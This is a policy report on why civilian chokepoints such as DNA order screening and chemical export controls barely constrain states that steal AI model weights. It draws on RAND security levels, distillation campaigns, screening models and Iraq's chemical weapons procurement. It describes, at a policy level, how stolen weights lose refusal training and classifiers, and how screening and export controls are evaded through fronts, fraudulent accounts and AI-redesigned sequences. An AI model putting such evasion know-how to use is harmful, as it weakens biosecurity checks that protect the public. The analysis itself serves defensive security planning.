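# Why civilian chokepoints barely constrain states that steal AI model weights

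## Weight theft, its possible perpetrators and the barriers that remain afterwards

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts billions of these numbers, which then hold what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treated the weights as the most critical thing to protect because they condense all the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into training. A thief who copies them avoids the training costs, which RAND cited as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

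Running a stolen model takes computing hardware, which states have, and costs much less than training one. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

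### What the developer loses

A company that hosts its own model can restrain users in several ways, all of which depend on the company keeping control of the model. First, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is contained in the weights. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that a thief can remove it. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who work on defending AI developers against states.

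Developers screen the traffic between user and model with classifiers, which are separate from the weights and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers two products with identical weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of a long company document by the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable 5 has the broader classifier coverage. A thief who copied the weights of either product would have both, without any classifiers unless he built some. An error at Anthropic shows how easily a model can run without its classifiers. The company's bioweapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Some 50,000 people held about 133 million exchanges there in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its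 bioweapon filters off*.

The last safeguard is the developer's monitoring of its accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to measure the uplift, meaning how much more harm the abusers did with the model than they would have done without it. Anthropic could study the abusers because their requests passed through its machines, and it could close their accounts. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. He was speaking of models that companies give away, but a thief with stolen weights is in the same position as someone who downloads published ones.

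Stealing a model's weights does not remove the barriers outside the model. A model produces text and code, so someone who wants to build a weapon with its help still needs materials, equipment, a place to work and people with practical skill. Someone who wants to attack a computer network still has to get past its defences. A downstream chokepoint is a barrier of this kind, outside the AI model, that a person must pass to turn the model's help into physical or digital harm. Examples include the screening of DNA orders and the licensing of sensitive exports. These chokepoints do not rely on the AI developer, so they still work after a theft, but how well they work depends on who stole the weights.

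### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted possible thieves by operational capacity (OC), a rough scale that combines funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. It then defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Attacker class | Operations in the class | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts, with moderate effort or no particular target | SL2 |
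| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and the top cyber powers, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions: the handful that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

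The scale ranks operations rather than countries. One government may run many OC4 operations in a year but an OC5 operation only when its leaders want something badly enough. Each class includes the abilities of every class below it. RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5.

The threat changes in kind between OC3 and OC4. RAND's team listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from password guessing to military takeover, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. States also spend less per attack than a price list would suggest, because they develop reusable tools and each additional operation costs little. To counter stronger attackers, the team recommends two independent layers of security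 at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, it also recommends keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2025 the study's first author, Sella Nevo, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its security depended on it, and that no existing facility could both defend frontier AI systems against such an attacker and make full use of them.

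RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is less pessimistic. It sets out a design for SL5 data centers in which trained models could run, and argues that proven technologies are enough to build them today. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It still needs detailed engineering and prototyping. It also covers only finished models, while developers must protect weights during training and research experiments as well.

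Developers are some way below this. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since no company publishes its level. A Financial Times report of December 2026 placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, that claim came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it.

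Other evidence supports the anonymous briefing, though. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She is now research director at an AI policy think tank, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Anthropic's own August risk report also supports the briefing. As ai.rud.is summarises it, the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states with novel attack methods. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. The company has little to gain from this admission, so it is better evidence than the anonymous briefing.

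### The record of theft

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them to describe their defences and provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. He argued that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI. Reuters obtained the letters, and its reporter Alexandra Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights have come to light.

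Khanna's letter links catastrophe to theft by non-state actors and lost advantage to theft by states. But a state program could also use a stolen model for weapons, and the outside barriers would then have to stop it. A state program here means a weapons or cyber effort that a government runs or directs.

Two leaks make up most of the public record. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND attributed neither leak to a government.

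Spying on AI developers by other means is better documented than weight theft. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, which copies much of its ability without obtaining the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing 16 million exchanges out of Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee about continuing attempts by DeepSeek. In September, American security agencies issued a warning that named six firms based in China and four families of American models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). By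 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

It is less clear how far the Chinese government is behind this, since the accusations concern companies. The House Homeland Security Committee did find state policy and capital behind the worldwide distribution of Chinese open-weight models, but funding a company's products is not the same as ordering its espionage. China has contested such charges. After an earlier congressional investigation of DeepSeek, a spokesman for its embassy called the claims "groundless" (The Washington Times, 2025). American opinion is also divided. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses described decades of technology theft that had strengthened Beijing and now extended to AI, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed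 at China, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026).

Insiders could also steal weights. Thiergart recalled an engineer at Google, a company with a strong reputation for security, who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Although the engineer took plans rather than model weights, the case shows that a trusted employee can carry valuable material out of a well-defended firm.

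None of these accounts describes a government stealing a frontier model's weights. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, and most such intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The public record would therefore contain few cases whether such thefts were rare or common and well hidden. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August report, stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation also make it harder to obtain a model's abilities in other ways, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

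### Gatekeepers and the ways around them

Every chokepoint downstream of a successful theft works in roughly the same way. A gatekeeper, such as a company, a licensing office or a laboratory, holds something the actor needs and can refuse to provide it. The refusal matters only if three conditions all hold. The actor must have no other source, and the gatekeeper must be free to refuse and able to tell a dangerous customer from an ordinary one.

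The simplest way for a state to avoid civilian chokepoints is to have its own production and laboratories, so that it never has to order from a supplier. Capable states also keep stocks of digital attack tools, and a state that already has a working tool does not need a seller. According to Gupta, the US National Security Agency warned in late 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If a stolen model helped them break the encryption, they could read this information without a supplier, because it is already in their own archives.

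A state may also have authority over the companies that control a chokepoint. Nextgov notes that policy analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires domestic companies to assist state intelligence work. The law does not deal with laboratory supplies, but it illustrates a power that no criminal gang has, because a company under such a duty cannot turn the government away as it could an ordinary customer. Governments also write the rules that make private firms screen their customers, and a government can exempt its own program from them. This authority ends at the border, so a supplier in another country can still refuse.

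A state that needs foreign goods can still get them through a front, an intermediary that looks like a legitimate buyer and passes on what it receives. The distillation campaigns worked this way. Anthropic could have refused the three companies if they had used their own names, so they hid behind fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did find the accounts and could tie them to particular firms, so disguise on that scale leaves traces. But by its own count, 16 million exchanges had already gone through, and closing the accounts did not recover the answers.

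Non-state actors, meaning individuals, gangs, terrorist groups and other bodies that do not act for a government, can also use some of these escapes. A gang may set up a front company, and a skilled individual may make what a supplier would not sell him. A state also has money, time, staff and legal cover, and it need not fear its own police. Even for a state, an escape can yield inferior goods, expose the program to foreign intelligence services or take months, so a barrier that cannot stop a government may still delay it. A poor state with little industry may have to rely on fronts for nearly everything.

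A developer deciding how heavily to guard a dangerous model might settle for somewhat weaker protection on the grounds that a thief would still need materials, equipment and skilled people, and that many thieves would fail to get them. How much weaker depends on chokepoint credit, which is the share of the expected harm from weight theft that a downstream chokepoint removes. This share may well be large when the thief is a criminal gang or a small terrorist group. The question is how much of it remains when the thief is a state.

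RAND's scale gives a reason to consider the remaining barriers separately for each kind of thief before calculating their effect. A developer whose defences meet SL3 already keeps out most criminals, terrorists and amateurs, whom a careful supplier would also turn away. The operations that still reach the weights are mostly OC4 and OC5, which belong largely to governments. If the developer also credits itself with the full value of the outside barriers, it double-counts the thieves its own defences have already stopped.

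## DNA synthesis screening

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that laboratories send them. Most buyers work on vaccines, diagnostics, crops and other ordinary research. But some viruses have genomes short enough for scientists to assemble from purchased pieces. In 2002 microbiologists built one from scratch for $300,000, and the equivalent DNA would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wrote the essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Screening is the check that a company makes before it ships an order.

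Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 possible chokepoints in the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none more promising than synthetic DNA. Almost anyone who engineers a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needs it, and relatively few companies can make gene-length pieces well. A DNA company also sees what its product encodes as well as who is buying it, while a pipette seller sees only the buyer. If any biological barrier could justify weaker protection for model weights, screening DNA orders should be a leading candidate.

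### From order to shipment

When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This costs little because free tools can check thousands of base pairs (the letters of DNA) per second, and IFP argues that providers can no longer use expense or technical difficulty as an excuse not to screen. But companies disagree about which sequences belong in the databases. No government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard by June 2026, so an industry consortium had begun writing one and had sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

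The company also checks the customer by looking at the buyer's publications and employer and searching sanctions lists for the buyer's name. This takes its staff more labour than the sequence check. IFP cites a study in which customer checks cost $14.04 each with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate.

If the software flags a sequence, or the customer looks suspicious, somebody has to follow up. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes this costs €100 per flagged order and calls the figure conservative. A match does not prove bad intent, because people who develop treatments need to work with dangerous organisms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, built a synthetic version of a deadly virus to test more quickly whether existing treatments would work against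 it. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the sequence makes sense for this buyer. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company then fulfils, delays or rejects the order.

### Who has to screen

No law in the United States requires every DNA company to screen orders. The federal government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and finalised a revision in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In April 2024 the White House attached conditions to federal research money. Its framework, which the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from providers that followed the rules. An executive order of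 May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement took 18 months.

The new US policy on DNA synthesis screening came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, explains its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The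 policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later administration can rewrite it. Funding is also uncertain. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the funds for its share of the work.

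Two bipartisan bills could reach the rest of the market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write regulations. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Mandatory screening also has support outside biosecurity circles. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, called for it, and the signatories included life scientists, technologists, national security experts, former White House officials and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

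The European Union has no general duty to screen either. RAND found that some providers there check orders voluntarily, while others check less thoroughly or not at all. In a proposal published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission describes national rules as divergent or absent. Its proposed Biotech Act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary. In June 2026 health ministers settled their position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the Act itself, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports. The Act was still a proposal when a committee of Austria's upper house discussed it on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

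The British government named mandatory screening as a priority in its 2025 Biological Security Strategy, but IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had not yet put mandates into effect. IFP credits leading Chinese providers with significant voluntary steps, and some Chinese companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have screened by choice for more than a decade.

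### Results with ordinary customers

Voluntary screening has left large gaps. The Sentinel Bio team had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a co-working space, and nobody asked any questions. One delivery is weak evidence about an industry of roughly 200 gene-length providers, but IFP also cites a 2025 study suggesting that many of them had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed that study's methods, and IFP replies that three other studies support the general finding.

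Those three remain unpublished, partly to avoid revealing weak spots, so outsiders cannot check them, and the people who cite them work for an organisation that funds the field. Their account does fit the incentives, though. Screening costs a company money and mostly benefits others, and under the 2024 framework American providers vouched for their own screening. Later tests found that some of them did it badly. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so companies have no past disaster to point to, and nobody has measured screening against a real attack.

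Even a conscientious company depends on its screening software. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led study in *Science* reported that screening programs missed some protein sequences that AI tools had redesigned. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* explains that the researchers ran these tests on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. IFP adds that a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. It therefore considers this weakness less urgent than the fact that many companies do not screen.

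The repair worked because the screening companies could fix the software before the findings became public. A state that found a similar gap with a stolen model would have no reason to report it, so the companies might keep using faulty software without knowing it.

Imperfect screening can still be worth its cost. RAND estimated that the EU would gain a net €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion from a condition on research funding and about €4.6 billion from a general mandate. Sentinel Bio helped fund this study too. RAND's explanation for the benefit is that near-universal coverage reduces "casual or opportunistic misuse" and forces determined attackers to make more attempts. A government has the resources to make more attempts than anyone else.

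### The case for 80% coverage

ChinaTalk warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP disagrees. It proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. IFP argues that meeting these targets would meaningfully reduce the risk even if some companies still didn't screen.

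IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. American cities began to adopt it in the 1980s and 1990s. Thieves could not tell which cars had the device, and according to IFP, theft fell sharply in those cities even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. Someone who cannot tell which DNA companies screen would face a similar risk, since any order might start an investigation. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the companies that screen.

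The estimate comes from a model that the Sentinel Bio team built in 2025 with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. It is a Markov chain, a series of steps with a probability attached to each. Before ordering anything, the attacker may lose his nerve or the police may stop him. If he places an order, he succeeds if the company does not screen or its screening fails. A company that catches him may report him, but if he is still free and willing, he tries again. In this model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, while the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP describes 80% as a target rather than a threshold with special significance.

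A simplified version of the chain makes it easier to see how much depends on the attacker. Suppose that 80% of companies screen, that screening catches nine dangerous orders in ten, and that the attacker chooses companies at random. The chance that working screening blocks an order is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance that the order gets through is 0.28. Let q be the chance that a blocked order ends the whole effort, through arrest or discouragement. The attacker's chance of eventual success, P, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of being blocked, carrying on and succeeding later:

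P = 0.28 + 0.72 × (1 − q) × P

so that

P = 0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × (1 − q)).

The same calculation for 30% coverage uses 0.73 and 0.27 in place of 0.28 and 0.72.

| Chance that a blocked order ends the effort (q) | Eventual success at 30% coverage | Eventual success at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 28% |
| 50% | 84% | 44% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are illustrations, not IFP's results. They leave out people who never place an order because they fear the consequences, and including them would make screening look more effective against private attackers. They also assume that each attempt is independent and free of charge. Still, they show that higher coverage achieves little unless a blocked order has consequences. Raising coverage from 30% to 80% cuts the chance of success by almost half for someone who faces an even chance of being stopped after each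 blocked order, but it makes no difference to the eventual outcome for someone who can always try again.

A state program belongs near the bottom of the table because it can pay for further attempts and has no reason to fear its own police. A developer that used the 80% target to count chokepoints as protection against a government would be relying on a model that assumes attackers fear the police.

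Advocates of screening do not generally claim more than this. IFP writes of a "bad actor" whom law enforcement may catch, and its essay discusses governments as regulators, funders and customers rather than as attackers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 also quotes, welcomed the new American policy and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make things harder for skilled people acting alone. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, also refers to "bad actors", which could include a hostile government, but the bill's remedy is to have companies check orders and customers. None of these advocates says outright that screening cannot stop a state. They argue for screening because it could stop private attackers, and that argument does not depend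 on its stopping states.

### Synthesizers, providers and collections

A government can avoid screening by DNA suppliers by making the DNA itself, and benchtop synthesizers already let laboratories do this on site. The new American policy tries to extend screening to these machines by requiring them to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. IFP believes that modern cryptography can enforce screening even on a machine with no network connection.

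Both measures depend on the manufacturer. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to new machines in the United States. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. A government that designs its own synthesizer, or commissions one from a domestic company, can decide whether the machine should block any sequences.

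Benchtop machines cannot yet fully replace a commercial supplier. IFP says few are in use and they are still progressing towards longer sequences. Making gene-length DNA with few errors requires sophisticated chemistry and quality control that an individual cannot reproduce at home. For a government with a biotechnology industry, this is an engineering project that roughly 200 companies, including some startups, have already completed.

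Many governments would not have to build a facility, because suitable companies already operate on their territory. IFP estimates that there are 200 gene-length providers, with 33% in China (about 66 companies), 25% in the United States (about 50) and 11% in the EU (about 22). A government's authority over these companies affects every stage of screening after the software compares the sequence. Suppliers check that the customer is a legitimate institution, and a national laboratory normally is one. The CDC had a good reason to build its synthetic virus, but a supplier has little means of telling a government's defensive research from offensive research, since both can involve the same organisms.

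If the company becomes suspicious of an order, it reports it to the authorities. In the United States, flagged orders will go to federal bodies such as the FBI. When the customer is a secret program of the same government, the report goes to the government that placed the order. That government can also exempt its program from the rules or instruct the company to fill the order. This doesn't show that any government uses commercial DNA companies for weapons, but it means screening would be a poor way to stop one that wanted to.

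An international agreement on screening would not necessarily constrain states. ChinaTalk argues that the United States and China should discuss screening in their AI talks, and that neither has a strong reason to oppose it. If both required their companies to screen orders, private customers would find it harder to avoid the stricter country's rules by ordering from the more permissive one. But each government would still supervise its own companies, and neither would inspect the other's state laboratories.

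Outsiders may not agree on which companies a state controls. In June 2026 the US Department of War put WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contract research and manufacturing company, on a list of Chinese military companies, claiming that the state indirectly owned the firm and that the firm had indirect ties to the armed forces. WuXi AppTec denied this and sued. In August a court granted a preliminary injunction, and the department removed the company but kept the option of listing it again, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The dispute was about ownership and affiliation, not DNA orders, but a foreign government trying to judge whether a DNA provider could refuse its own state would face the same kind of disagreement.

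Some state programs may not need synthesis at all. IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint, because someone who already has an organism does not have to build its genome. Gronvall also noted that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. States produced biological weapons long before they could order genes. In 1979, 23 years before microbiologists assembled the virus genome that cost $300,000, dozens of people died in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Later investigations traced the outbreak to an accidental release from a military biological weapons program. A government that has kept such organisms, or holds them for medical and defensive research, already has what a private attacker would have to order.

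A collection of existing pathogens is less useful for making a new one. IFP says almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and AI has begun to help with this kind of design. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. If a stolen model could one day produce dangerous designs, a state with old stocks but no synthesis industry would still need a foreign supplier to build them, while a state with domestic providers would not.

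### Can supplier countries cut a government off?

Defenders of the chokepoint can reply that state-owned synthesizers still need chemicals, replacement parts and maintenance. If only a few countries make these, their governments could refuse to supply a weapons program even if no DNA company refuses.

The United States, China and the EU account for about 70% of gene-length DNA providers. This concentration can help them restrict a government outside the group, but it gives little leverage over one inside it. The others could blockade China, for instance, but China has more providers than any other country. Machines and reagents may come from fewer countries than finished DNA does. If so, restricting them would give more leverage, at least until the targeted state developed substitutes.

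Reagents are also harder to screen than DNA. IFP values synthetic DNA as a chokepoint because the sequence can reveal what a customer intends, whereas common laboratory supplies reveal much less. A reagent company cannot tell from a shipment which sequence the buyer will print. Supplier countries would therefore have to restrict much of the target's civilian biotechnology, or accept that some of what they sell might reach a weapons program. Such restrictions would also hurt suppliers that depend on the target's industry. Legal 500 warns that American drug developers cannot quickly end their reliance on Chinese research and manufacturing firms. A weapons program might also need only a small part of what a national industry consumes, so existing stocks could supply it throughout a long embargo.

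Commercial pressure works better on companies than on state laboratories that make DNA only for their own use, because those laboratories have no customers to lose. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty. IFP describes a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

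A government without a synthesis industry has to buy DNA abroad, where a company can refuse the order and may report it to a foreign government. Even a refused order, if reported, could reveal that a program exists and what it is working on, and the supplier's records could help investigators years later. Such a government might decide that another attempt was too risky, which puts its q above zero. It could instead try to import the equipment to make its own DNA, if the exporting countries will license the sale.

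## Export controls on precursors and equipment

Export controls let the seller's government stop goods from leaving the country. They cover precursors, the chemicals used to make a finished product, and equipment such as reaction vessels and fermenters. Paint makers, drug companies and farmers need many of the same goods, so officials cannot ban the trade outright. Advocates of screening DNA orders mostly have private attackers in mind, but governments designed export controls to stop other governments. Export controls are therefore a better test of whether trade restrictions can hold back a state program.

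### Lists, licences and inspections

Governments began to control this trade because Iraq had used it to make chemical weapons. In March 1984 a UN team sent to Iran by the Secretary-General verified an Iraqi chemical attack, as SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recorded at the time. Iraq had bought some of its precursors legally, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Australia Group* (2023). Several countries started to license such exports, but their rules differed and buyers could easily evade them, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*.

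Australia called a meeting in Brussels in 1985 to align national export controls. Fifteen countries and the European Commission attended. The participants became known as the Australia Group, which now consists of 42 countries and the EU. It has no charter and works by consensus. Its members agree on common lists of precursors, dangerous organisms and manufacturing equipment, and each member enforces the lists under its own law. The group concentrated on states until June 2002, when members decided to deal with terrorists and other non-state actors as well, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*.

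A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its own government. Officials look at who the buyer is, what the buyer says the goods are for and whether the buyer might pass them on. The buyer usually signs an end-user certificate, naming the final user and promising that the goods will stay with that user. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), members refuse a licence only if they have a particular concern about diversion to weapons, because they do not want to obstruct ordinary trade. Since 2002 members have also had to consult any other member that has already refused the same sale, and to stop exports of unlisted goods if a weapons program could use them.

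Export controls apply when goods cross a border, so a government needs no licence to buy from a chemical company on its own territory. If it did need one, it would be the authority issuing it. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, does not belong to the Australia Group, although it has export controls of its own.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further because it applies inside a country as well as at its borders. It forbids members to make or hold chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules:

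- Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and close relatives with almost no civilian use. A country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

Members must declare the plants that handle these chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. Members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the convention, and they need a written assurance of peaceful use before selling Schedule 3 chemicals there.

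These routine inspections take place at plants that a government has chosen to declare. A member that suspects a hidden plant in another country can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government can also stay out of the convention, as Syria did until 2013.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every country, including those that have not signed the weapons treaties. It requires governments to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to keep effective controls on related materials, including at their borders. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a government's own weapons laboratory falls outside the definition.

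### Iraq

Iraq established a large chemical weapons program in 1981, a year into its war with Iran. At the time, it could make neither the precursors nor the process equipment, according to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006). It took its basic methods from open publications and patents, so it mainly lacked physical goods.

In *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers between the mid-1970s and 1990, including government agencies, companies and individual brokers. Only some of them knew what Iraq wanted the goods for. About 95% of the precursors and the vast majority of the chemical processing equipment came from abroad, and foreign contractors designed most of the plants. In the early years Iraq could buy openly, with ordinary contracts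 and bank accounts, because no international controls on such goods existed. By the end of 1984, when the first licensing rules were appearing, it had produced hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents.

The controls stopped some purchases. Iraq tried to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant, but exporters' licensing rules blocked the sale. The rules could do little about equipment already in the country. Iraq took equipment from civilian facilities that had acquired it for legitimate work, and converted a foreign-built vaccine plant to weapons production.

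UNMOVIC found that Iraq's chemical program was short of both precursors and equipment in the late 1980s. Its later history, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, attributes the shortages largely to new export controls in the countries where Iraq preferred to buy. Neither account gives the length of the resulting delay, but a Dutch criminal case provides a rough measure for one important precursor.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold this chemical to Iraq. In a judgment quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), the Court of Appeal in The Hague found that all other deliveries had ended by some point in 1984, when many suppliers pulled out under international pressure. Van Anraat's first shipment arrived towards the summer of 1985. Iraq therefore got no new supplies of the precursor for at least about half a year, and perhaps for more than a year.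 It seems to have had enough in stock to cover much of the gap, since it used chemical weapons again in March 1985.

After that, Iraq was able to get the chemical again, and Van Anraat delivered at least 1,116 tonnes in 20 shipments by the spring of 1988. He bought it in the United States and Japan, both founding participants in the Australia Group, and traded through companies in several other countries. The court found that he supplied at least 38% of the chemical Iraq obtained between 1980 and 1988. Up to 62% may therefore have reached Iraq before the other suppliers withdrew. The court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in 2007, almost two decades after his last delivery.

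According to UNMOVIC, Iraq's wider network also bought through brokers in third countries, used false end-user certificates and ordered under the cover of the oil industry and civilian ministries. Iraq shifted its purchases to countries with weaker controls and tried to buy more than it needed while it still could. UNMOVIC counted over 1,000 tonnes of precursors that arrived through such channels, which probably overlaps with Van Anraat's sales.

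Iraq's chemical weapons program kept growing after the controls began. Almost two-thirds of the chemical weapons Iraq used against Iran were used in the last 18 months of the war, which ended in August 1988, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion (CIA 2004). Iraq might have produced even more without the controls, but it still fought its largest chemical campaigns two to three years after they took effect.

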